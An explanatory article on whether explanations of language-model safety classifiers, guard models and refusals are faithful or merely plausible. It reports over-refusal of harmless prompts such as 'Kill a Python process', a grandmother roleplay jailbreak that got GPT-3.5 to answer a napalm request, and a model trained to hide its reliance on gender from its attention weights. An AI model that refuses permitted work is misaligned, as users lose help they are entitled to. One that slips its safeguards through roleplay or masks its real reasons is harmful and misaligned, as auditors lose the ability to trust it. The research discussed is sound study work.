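# Plausibility versus faithfulness in explanations of language-model safety classification

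## What safety classification is and what is offered to explain it

In safety classification, a language model sorts text into harmful and harmless. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Companies that run chatbots use safety classification to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A chatbot also does a version of it itself when it answers some requests and declines others. Users whose requests are refused, moderators who handle appeals and engineers who fix mistakes all want to know why a text was classified as it was, and researchers offer several kinds of explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the classification.

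### Classifiers, guard models and refusals

Before chatbots became common, safety classification mostly meant detecting hate speech and toxic comments. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual method to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that read a whole passage at once and generate no replies. Developers add a classification head, a small final layer that produces one score per label, and train the result on comments labelled by people. HateBERT, for example, is a BERT model trained further on abusive content from Reddit. Such a classifier outputs a number, such as a probability of 0.93 that a comment is toxic.

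A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and most guard models write the label as text. The best-known early one is Llama Guard, which Meta built by fine-tuning its general-purpose model Llama-2-7B. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gives a typical prompt template. It starts with the task and a list of unsafe content categories, followed by the conversation, and ends by asking for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, the violated categories on the second. With small changes, the same template works for a user's message or a chatbot's reply. These are separate questions, because a polite refusal to give bomb-making instructions is a harmless response to a harmful prompt. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists three tasks for another guard model, WildGuard: detecting malicious intent in a query, detecting safety risks in a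 response, and measuring how often a model refuses.

A chat model has no separate output for a safety label. Its developers train it on examples of requests it should decline, and it then declines some requests and answers others. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the typical training example into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a reason that states what is wrong with the request. A chat model may also decline a task because it lacks the means to do it, so a refusal does not always mean that the model judged the request harmful.

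Refusals of harmless requests have drawn the most interest. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, plus 200 harmful prompts for contrast. For example, "Kill a Python process", which means stopping a running Python program, contrasts with "kill a person". They sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Some partial refusals were odd. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 first declined to promote anything harmful and then listed safe and legal ways to pass the time.

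The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. When Röttger and colleagues removed its original system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, full refusals fell to 14%. So whether the model refuses a request can depend on what else is in its input.

Leading models now rarely make this mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them when testers used it directly, without a system prompt, and 0.34% on claude.ai. Much of the research on explanations still uses smaller open models because anyone can inspect their internals.

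### From a prompt to a verdict

All these systems share one architecture, the transformer. The request "How do I kill a Python process?" passes through it as follows.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This request becomes about eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, and a chat model adds a few marker tokens around them. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers in a table it learned during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

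The lists then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted average of material from the other tokens within its reach, and the weights depend on how well the tokens match. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a plain small neural network) then works on each token's list separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that the list is a running sum to which every block contributes. With h for the list of one token at the start of a layer, and with some rescaling left out, the layer computes:

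- h′ = h + attention(h, the lists of earlier tokens)
- h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the sum it has reached at that layer. The hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is also a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and we can determine how far apart two hidden states are or which side of a boundary one falls on.

In a model that generates text, a token cannot attend to the tokens after it. The hidden state at "kill" is therefore identical at every layer in "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?", because the words that distinguish the two requests come later. BERT, which does not generate text, attends in both directions. To represent a whole prompt with a single hidden state, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses the one at the last token, which can draw on everything before it. Jiao and colleagues instead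 average the hidden states of all the tokens.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score. In a guard model, the scores that matter are those for "safe" and "unsafe". If "unsafe" scores 1 higher than "safe", it is about 2.7 times as probable. A toxicity classifier ends the same way, but with a few labels instead of a vocabulary.

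In a chat model the verdict is harder to locate. The model generates its reply one token at a time, so a refusal is spread over several words. Röttger and colleagues tried to detect refusals automatically by looking for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method wrongly counted GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the answer began with condolences.

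### Probes and AUROC

Hidden states are numbers, so researchers usually use a probe to find out what information they hold. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model stays unchanged. To build one, a researcher runs prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is above zero. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and training had produced the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −1. A state of (2, 1) for "How do I kill a person?" would score 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, which is harmful. A state of (1, 2) for the Python request would score 2×1 − 1×2 − 1 = −1, which is harmless. The points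 that score zero form a straight line between these two states. With 4,096 numbers, they form the equivalent of a flat plane.

Khatri and colleagues use a larger probe, a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Jiao and colleagues fit a linear probe at every layer, keep the numbers with the largest weights, and train another classifier on them. Both teams report F1, which falls with each missed harmful text and each false alarm. Khatri and colleagues' probe scored between 82.7% and 99.1% on three sets of test prompts. Jiao and colleagues' classifier, which uses the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, averaged 86.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4% for a guard model built from the same base.

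Unlike F1, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off between harmful and harmless. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6 (the Python request), 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the harmful prompt scores higher in all but one, 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe misses one harmful prompt and wrongly flags one harmless prompt, for an F1 of 0.67. If the cut-off drops to 0.35, the probe catches all three harmful prompts and F1 rises to 0.86, but the AUROC does not change.

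Probes can classify content or help researchers study how a model behaves, and these two uses are easy to confuse. Anthropic uses one for classification. It screens all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 with a probe on the model's internal activations and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That second model and the probe together determine whether to block the conversation. Researchers also attach probes to chat models to learn something about how they come to refuse. Removing such a probe would not change what the chat model refuses or how it answers.

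### Three explanations of one refusal

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives an example in which a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B is asked "How can I kill a Python process?" and replies that it cannot assist with illegal or harmful activities. An explanation of this refusal could take any of three forms.

One kind of explanation is a set of highlighted words, called a rationale. Here the obvious candidate is "kill". Some methods find these words after the model has produced its output, by removing words and checking how the output changes. Kim and Kim did this for refusals by measuring how removing a token changed the probability distribution over the first word of the reply. They compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on refusals that open with the stock statement and one trained on the reasons alone. They checked the attributions by hand for 79 harmless XSTest prompts, and found that the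 first version's fell mainly on risky words in 48 cases, while the second version's fell on meaningful parts of the request in 78.

Other systems produce the highlights themselves. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard with two classifiers on a shared encoder, one that gives the verdict and one that labels the words justifying it. The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is instructed to output a label and the exact unsafe words or phrases. When the label is "safe", the explanation must be the fixed phrase "safe prompt", so only unsafe verdicts come with words from the input.

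The second form of explanation is a written reason. The refusal in the Python case gives one, claiming that the request concerns illegal or harmful activities. Guard models can write reasons too. *TRACE* (2026) lists several that do, among them Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which gives a label, a risk category and an explanation. The reason may come before or after the verdict. In the training examples of Kim and Kim that keep both parts in the standard order, the refusal comes first and the reason follows. *Think Before Refusal* reverses the order by training the model to reflect on the request before it answers. After that training, Llama-2-7B described the Python question as a programming-related operation and explained how to stop the process. At an intermediate setting, with less reflection in the training, it neither refused nor fully helped, and advised that killing a Python process is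 generally not recommended.

The third form of explanation refers to the model's internal states. On this account, the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups with a simple boundary between them (a property called separability), and the model refused because the Python request fell in the harmful group. Khatri and colleagues state the underlying idea when they conclude that safety-relevant information "already lives in LLM hidden states". Jiao and colleagues speculate that models learn general concepts of harmfulness from the varied text of their early training. The evidence offered for this kind of explanation is usually a probe and a score such as F1 or AUROC.

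The three answers point to different repairs. Röttger and colleagues suspected lexical overfitting, an oversensitivity to particular words. If "kill" alone caused the verdict, more training examples with harmless uses of the word should help. If the model had classed stopping a program as an illegal activity, it would need to learn what a process is. If the request's hidden state lay just across a boundary that governs refusal, an engineer could try to move the state or the boundary without changing the training data. An engineer who picks the wrong repair may retrain the model and find that it still refuses to discuss Python processes. Engineers therefore need to know when a highlighted word, written reason or separability finding explains why the system gave its verdict.

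## Plausibility and faithfulness defined

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Both terms were already in use, but many researchers conflated them or did not say which one they were measuring.

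An explanation can meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, a classifier's developers could train a second model to explain its verdicts, using explanations that people wrote for similar verdicts. The second model's explanations would sound convincing because they imitate human ones, but nothing in this training connects them to what happens inside the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an example from the criminal courts. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions, but the model in fact relied on the defendant's address. The judge might well object to this, but has no reason to check whether the model used the address. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation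 may be the worst possible outcome in such a case. They add that even experts tend to assume explanations are faithful when nothing guarantees it.

### Four combinations

Suppose two hate-speech classifiers both label the comment "Immigrants are vermin" as hateful. Classifier A relies on the word "vermin" and would give the same label whichever group the comment named. Classifier B ignores that word and relies on "immigrants", which appeared mostly in hateful comments in its training data. It therefore also labels "Immigrants run the bakery" as hateful. An explanation that highlights one word of the original comment can then fall into any of four cells:

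| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Classifier A relies on "vermin", and the highlight is "vermin" | Classifier B relies on "immigrants", and the highlight is "vermin" |
| **Implausible** | Classifier B relies on "immigrants", and the highlight is "immigrants" | Classifier A relies on "vermin", and the highlight is "are" |

The two plausible explanations are identical, so a moderator who sees the comment, the verdict and the highlighted word "vermin" cannot tell whether the system is A or B.

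The faithful but implausible explanation is the most useful of the four for fixing the system. A moderator would find the highlight "immigrants" odd, because naming a group does not make a comment hateful, but the highlight exposes a real defect in classifier B. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that an explanation may be implausible either because the model does not reason as people do or because the explanation is unfaithful. The moderator cannot tell which is true just from finding the explanation odd.

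### A heat map that helps people and explains nothing

An explanation that helps people make better decisions does not necessarily tell them something true about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg devised a thought experiment to show this, using a heat map that scores every word and punctuation mark in the input by how much it mattered to the output. In their imaginary system, the map gives high scores to random content words whenever the model's output is correct, and to random punctuation marks whenever the output is wrong.

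Suppose a moderator uses this system to check 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. Without explanations or time to read the comments closely, she might accept all 100 and be right 80 times. With the maps, she notices that 20 verdicts appear to rest on commas, finds this absurd, and reverses them, so she is right all 100 times. But every map was false, because the classifier did not rely on the commas in those 20 cases or on the random words in the other 80. The maps helped her identify which verdicts were right without showing how the classifier had reached them.

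No real system is this extreme, but a weaker version could easily occur. Users will do better whenever explanations look more sensible for correct outputs than for wrong ones, even if the connection is slight. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject user performance as a measure of faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats it as a third criterion, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach their goal. The imaginary heat map does help them, so it has high utility even though it has no faithfulness.

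Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation's quality. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's computation (if they could, they would not need the explanation), so their opinions measure plausibility. A common test that compares a model's highlights with rationales marked by human annotators also measures plausibility. For the comment about vermin, annotators would mark "vermin", so the unfaithful explanation of classifier B would score high and the faithful one low.

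A related rule excludes gold labels, the correct answers that people assigned to the test examples. An explanation method has to work for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Classifier B might label "Immigrants run the bakery" as hateful when the gold label is "harmless". No annotator could mark the words that make the sentence hateful, but the verdict still has a faithful explanation, which is that B relied on "immigrants".

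### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Without human judgement, researchers need some other sign that an explanation matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they called the model, prediction and linearity assumptions. They did not endorse these assumptions, and Lyu and colleagues later raised objections to each.

According to the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, an explanation method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models whose outputs always agree. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this idea to test attention weights as explanations, by training models to mimic another model's outputs with different attention weights. The assumption is doubtful, though, because programs can give identical results by different steps, as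 sorting algorithms do.

The model assumption also implies that an explanation is unfaithful if following it leads to different decisions from the model's. Some explanations can be run as programs, such as the rule "label a comment hateful if it mentions immigrants". Researchers can count how often such a rule agrees with the model, a score called fidelity. If the rule matches classifier B on 95 of 100 comments, its fidelity is 95%, and the other five comments show that it doesn't fully describe how B decides.

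For explanations that cannot run as programs, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, rather than judge whether the explanation is good. Lyu and colleagues warn that plausibility can still affect the results. People may predict wrongly because the explanation is hard to understand, or may unintentionally give their own answer instead of the model's. An explanation can also state the output directly. For example, a written reason that contains the words "this comment is hateful" makes the output easy to predict but reveals little about how the model works.

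Under the prediction assumption, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose someone adds an exclamation mark to "Immigrants are vermin", the classifier's output barely changes, and the highlight moves from "vermin" to "are". Under this assumption, the method that produced the highlights is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues object that, given two pictures of cats that differ only in the length of the fur, a model could recognise one cat by the shape of its body and the other by its ears. A faithful explanation would then have to change from one picture to the next. They conclude that stability is a poor measure of faithfulness, although stable explanations are easier for people to follow.

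Heat maps depend on the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. If this holds, a heat map can be faithful, and researchers can test it by deleting the words with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the map was wrong about those words. But words often work together. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the meaning of "kill" depends on "process", so neither word has a fixed contribution of its own. Deleting a word can also change the output simply because the remaining sentence is unlike anything in the model's training data.

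Tests built on these assumptions are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it. One pair of similar comments with very different highlights is evidence against a method's faithfulness, but showing that no such pair exists would require checking an enormous number of comments.

Researchers can get closer to a positive test of faithfulness by building a model that they know relies on a particular cue. Lyu and colleagues describe one such design, in which researchers assign positive and negative labels to film reviews at random, so that nothing in the reviews predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that predicts these labels better than chance must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation should highlight them. Failing this test counts against an explanation method, but a method that passes may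 still fail on an ordinary classifier, which can draw on many cues at once.

### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

The definition of faithfulness refers to a model's "reasoning process", which is not an obvious concept. In one sense it is the entire computation, every multiplication in every layer. Lyu and colleagues note that a copy of all the model's weights would then be a perfectly faithful explanation, though it would not convince anyone. Any explanation people can use has to leave out most of the computation.

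A more practical answer treats the reasoning process as a chain of causes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, counts an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes causal information about how the model reached its decision. The description can be coarse or detailed, and both kinds can be true of the same verdict. For example, "Classifier B relied on the word 'immigrants'" describes a cause in the input, while an account of which layers carried information about that word would describe causes inside the model.

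The causal reading also means that finding a piece of information inside a model does not show that the model used it to reach its output. Lyu and colleagues distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses, and they cite experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which language models encoded the tense and number of words even though these had no bearing on the task.

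Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue that no method will achieve it, even on the causal reading. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs, which researchers will find if they look. Since nearly every method fails this standard, calling a method "unfaithful" is little help in deciding whether it is good enough to use.

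Their argument is strongest against methods meant to explain every output of a model, and weaker against a modest claim about one verdict. For example, the claim "If the comment had not contained the word 'immigrants', classifier B would have labelled it harmless" can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything about B's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree instead, and suggest two ways to do so. Researchers could compare models and tasks, since a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They could also compare regions of the input space, meaning groups of similar inputs. In safety classification, highlights might be reliable for short comments with an open insult but unreliable for sarcasm or long conversations. A moderator could then trust the highlights only on those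 short comments.

Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact measures to others, and there is still no agreed scale. Sun notes in a thesis submitted in July 2026 that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly to check a measure against it. Sun and colleagues trained models to score better on one measure of how faithful their written reasoning is, and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. They conclude that these measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. A score such as "80% faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

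### What users, auditors and developers need

The amount and kind of faithfulness an explanation needs depend on who will use it. A person whose post a platform has removed mainly wants to know whether an appeal is worthwhile. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act gives that person a right to a statement of reasons. The article lists removed and demoted posts, suspended payments and suspended accounts, but not chatbot refusals.

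According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the statement must include "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and, where applicable, information on the use of automated means. It must also name the law or term of service at issue and explain why the content falls under it. The statement must be clear, and specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

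These duties draw on both criteria. Stating the facts "relied on" requires faithfulness, because a platform that cites "vermin" when its classifier relied on "immigrants" has named the wrong fact. But a person could write a sound explanation of why a post breaks a rule by reading the post and the rule, without knowing anything about the classifier. Article 17 does not mention highlighted words or a model's internal states, or specify how a platform should establish what an automated system relied on.

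The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted about 3.8 billion of these statements from platforms over six months of 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. At that scale, platforms have a strong incentive to use standard wording.

A Dutch case shows how little a user can learn from a standard text. In 2023 the legal academic Danny Mekić criticised a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material in a post on X (formerly Twitter). X's automated system then restricted the visibility of his account. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, recounts that X took a month to answer Mekić's questions. X replied that it uses automated mechanisms to detect posts associated with child sexual exploitation and may limit their reach, but it neither confirmed nor denied that it had restricted him. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had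 not met the requirements of Article 17. X's description of its system may have been accurate, but Mekić could not use it to contest a particular decision.

EU data-protection law requires faithfulness more directly. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the resulting judgment, under which the firm that produced the score must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand how the firm used their data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable explanation. The ruling concerns personal data in credit scoring, so it does not settle what explanation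 a platform owes someone whose post it has removed.

A user who receives an unfaithful explanation can win an appeal and still be worse off for it. Suppose classifier B removes almost any post that mentions immigrants. It removes "Many immigrants rent flats full of vermin", and the platform gives "vermin" as the reason. The user replies that the word refers to rats. The Digital Services Act does not allow platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, so a member of staff reads the post and restores it. A week later B removes the same user's post about a bakery because it also mentions immigrants. The first explanation hid this pattern from the user.

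An auditor looks for this kind of pattern, and a plausible explanation can hide it. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained a model to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender for its predictions. Anyone who inspected the attention weights would have thought the model was unbiased. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rates, but an auditor cannot tell from these figures what causes the errors. To find that out, an auditor needs faithful explanations of many verdicts, including those that look reasonable.

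Developers also need faithfulness, because they have to decide what to repair. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a highlight can help a developer tell whether the model focused on the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. Developers can also work with explanations that would mean nothing to most users, such as a diagram of how relevance flows through a network's layers, so plausibility depends on the audience.

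### Whether to aim for plausibility

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that some uses call for plausibility more than faithfulness. Their example is a student who asks a chatbot for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, but saying so would not teach the student anything. The useful explanation is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, whether or not the model calculated it that way.

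Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a doctor who uses a model to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation lists blood-cell counts and serotonin levels, but its prediction was based on the number of days since the patient's last visit. The doctor finds the medical reasons convincing and may accept a wrong diagnosis. They conclude that explanations must be faithful in medicine, finance and law, while plausibility can come first in teaching and conversation.

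The student wants to understand factorials and has not asked how the chatbot works. A user who wants to learn a platform's rules is in a similar position. A clear account of why "Immigrants are vermin" breaks the rule on hate speech is useful to that user even if classifier B removed the comment for another reason. But the platform would then mislead the user if it presented this account as the reason for B's verdict.

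Agarwal and colleagues also think that the way chat models are usually trained favours plausibility. Developers train the models on text written by people and then reward answers that human raters approve of. Raters can judge whether an explanation sounds coherent, but not whether it matches the model's computation.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the result with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It refused to give the steps for making napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. When they asked it to play a grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, it complied, although the request still contained "napalm". They take this as evidence that the first explanation was unfaithful, but the evidence is weak. "Napalm" could have caused the first refusal, and the story about the grandmother could have outweighed it in the second request. The comparison shows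 that the word alone is not enough to make the model refuse.

In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers should not pursue plausibility at all. People explain their own behaviour sometimes to inform and sometimes to persuade. A user who asks for an explanation of a model's output wants to understand how it came about, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A system built to give plausible explanations is built to persuade. When its output is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the error harder to notice, and Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference to that between an innocent mistake and a lie.

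They show how this could happen in a system with two parts, a selector that picks words from a text and a predictor that receives only those words. The developers train the selector to pick the words that people would pick. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short, and the system wrongly labels the review negative. The real cause is "Iran", which is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. If the word were "Hawaii", the label would be positive. But people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the selector sends the predictor only "disappointed", and the user sees what looks like an innocent misreading. The highlight is faithful in a narrow sense, because "disappointed" is the only word the predictor received.

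Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to what they call social attribution, people's habit of reading intentions into behaviour. A user who sees a highlighted word assumes it plays a certain role, such as summing up what mattered in the text. An explanation should therefore be faithful, and the model should also work the way people will assume it does when they see the explanation.

For highlights, they reverse the order of the steps. The model first classifies the full text. The selector then picks some words, and the system checks that the model gives the same label when given only those words. If the selector chose "vermin" to explain classifier B's verdict, the check would fail because B does not label that word hateful on its own, but "immigrants" would pass. When the check passes, the user can treat the highlighted words as evidence that supports the verdict, though not necessarily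 as all the evidence the model used.

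## Deleting words to test explanations of hate and toxicity classifiers

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two scores that test highlighted words by deleting them, and hate speech researchers later adopted these scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, on subjects from film reviews to clinical trials, in which people marked the words or sentences that support each label.

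### Two scores and an example

Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and p the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text. The scores are then:

- comprehensiveness score = p(x) − p(x without r)
- sufficiency score = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting it removes the words the classifier relied on. It should have a low sufficiency score, because deleting everything else should barely lower the classifier's confidence. Either score is negative if the deletion makes the classifier more confident.

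Take again the two classifiers that label "Immigrants are vermin" as hateful, A because of "vermin" and B because of "immigrants". Suppose the explanation highlights "vermin" in both cases, and the classifiers give these probabilities of hatefulness:

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are vermin | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Immigrants are | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| vermin | 0.90 | 0.10 |

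For A, the comprehensiveness score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and the sufficiency score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. For B, the scores are 0.02 and 0.85. The same word is highlighted in both cases, but the scores show that it explains only A's verdict.

Many explanation methods give every word a number instead of picking out a few. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. With K deletion sizes, and r₁ to r_K for the tokens deleted at each size, the averaged comprehensiveness score is:

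- 1/(K + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to K, of [p(x) − p(x without r_k)]

The term for k = 0 is zero because no words have been deleted. If the probability for a 100-word comment falls by 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75 at the five sizes, the average over all six terms is 2.10/6 = 0.35. The sufficiency score is averaged in the same way.

DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare attention weights with LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness score on all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with the human rationales on five of them. They also scored random rankings of the words as a baseline for judging the size of the other scores. On film reviews, a random ranking had a comprehensiveness score of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for attention and 0.19 for LIME.

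### When either of two words is enough

Now suppose the comment is "Immigrants are vermin and parasites" and classifier A reacts to both insults. It gives the full comment a probability of 0.98. Without "vermin" the probability is 0.95, without "parasites" it is 0.96, and without both it is 0.15. Tested one at a time, the two words have comprehensiveness scores of 0.03 and 0.02, so each looks irrelevant although the classifier used both. The verdict is overdetermined, meaning that either word would have been enough to cause it without the other.

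The sufficiency score gives a hint that this has happened. The classifier gives "vermin" alone 0.90, for a sufficiency score of 0.08. If a word is enough for the classification but deleting it makes no difference, the text probably contains other words that support the same classification.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) includes a real example from Wikipedia discussion comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. One angry comment about a deleted page contained two attacks, but the human rationale covered only one. That rationale had a perfect sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score of 0.001.

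Deleting both insults together solves the problem in the invented comment, raising the comprehensiveness score to 0.83. But a tester has to know which words to combine, and a 20-word comment has over a million possible sets of words. To compute the averaged score, the tester deletes larger and larger groups of words, but only in the order that the explanation ranks them. An explanation method that itself deletes one word at a time will rank both insults near the bottom, so the tester will delete them late.

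In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for the set of words that scores best on the deletion test. They compared several methods, including LIME, on six text-classification datasets, giving each method the same amount of computation. Only one method consistently did better than trying random sets. It starts from several sets in parallel and improves each by small changes. But a search of this kind chooses words because they do well on the deletion test, so the test is not an independent check on them.

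### HateXplain and its human rationales

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) was the first hate-speech dataset with human rationales. The researchers used a list of offensive terms to find its 20,148 posts on Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Three paid crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. For hateful and offensive posts, they also highlighted the words that justified the label, usually five or six in a post of about 23 words. The three workers each chose a different label for 919 posts.

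Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers on these posts, including BERT and an older type of network, the BiRNN, which reads a text word by word in both directions. They trained some versions on the human highlights as well as the labels, by pushing the classifier's attention weights towards the words people had marked. They took the top five words by attention weight or LIME score as the classifier's rationale.

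They measured plausibility by comparing these rationales with the human ones. IOU F1 counts a match when the words that both sides marked make up more than half of all the words that either marked. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the full ranking and is high when the human-marked words come near the top. For faithfulness they used ERASER's two scores. Four of their ten combinations of classifier and method show the pattern:

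| Classifier and source of highlights | Accuracy | IOU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, attention | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN trained on human highlights, attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on human highlights, LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

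The classifiers rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. Of the ten combinations, the four that use BERT have the highest comprehensiveness scores and the lowest IOU F1 scores. AUPRC and comprehensiveness are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order.

The two BiRNN rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in whether the model was trained on human highlights. That training raised AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841, while comprehensiveness barely changed. The attention weights became more like the human highlights, but by this measure they reflected the classification no better than before. When Mathew and colleagues gave the human highlights more weight in training, plausibility improved further and comprehensiveness got worse.

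Training on human highlights also made classifiers less likely to mistake harmless posts that mention a targeted group for hateful ones. So developers may have good reason to do it even if the classifiers' own highlights become no more faithful.

### Annotators who mark different words

HateXplain merges the highlights of several workers into one set. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what this merging loses. In one post attacking supporters of immigration, all three workers marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only one marked "idiot", and only that worker called the post offensive rather than hateful. On average, the words that HateXplain's workers marked in common made up only 35% of all the words they marked. The figure was 67% in a second dataset, in which experts marked Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians.

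Muscato and colleagues retrained two existing methods on different versions of the human highlights. Some versions kept only the words that most workers chose, while others kept every word that any worker chose or weighted each word by how many workers chose it. The method that directly trains attention weights matched human highlights better. The other method, which first trains the model to fill in missing parts of the human highlights, did better on a variant of the deletion scores that weakens each word in proportion to its weight instead of deleting it. Both methods took their highlights from attention weights, which Muscato and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect the model's reasoning.

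They also found a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores are both good, so the two scores tend to improve together, although the paper describes the correlation as a trade-off.

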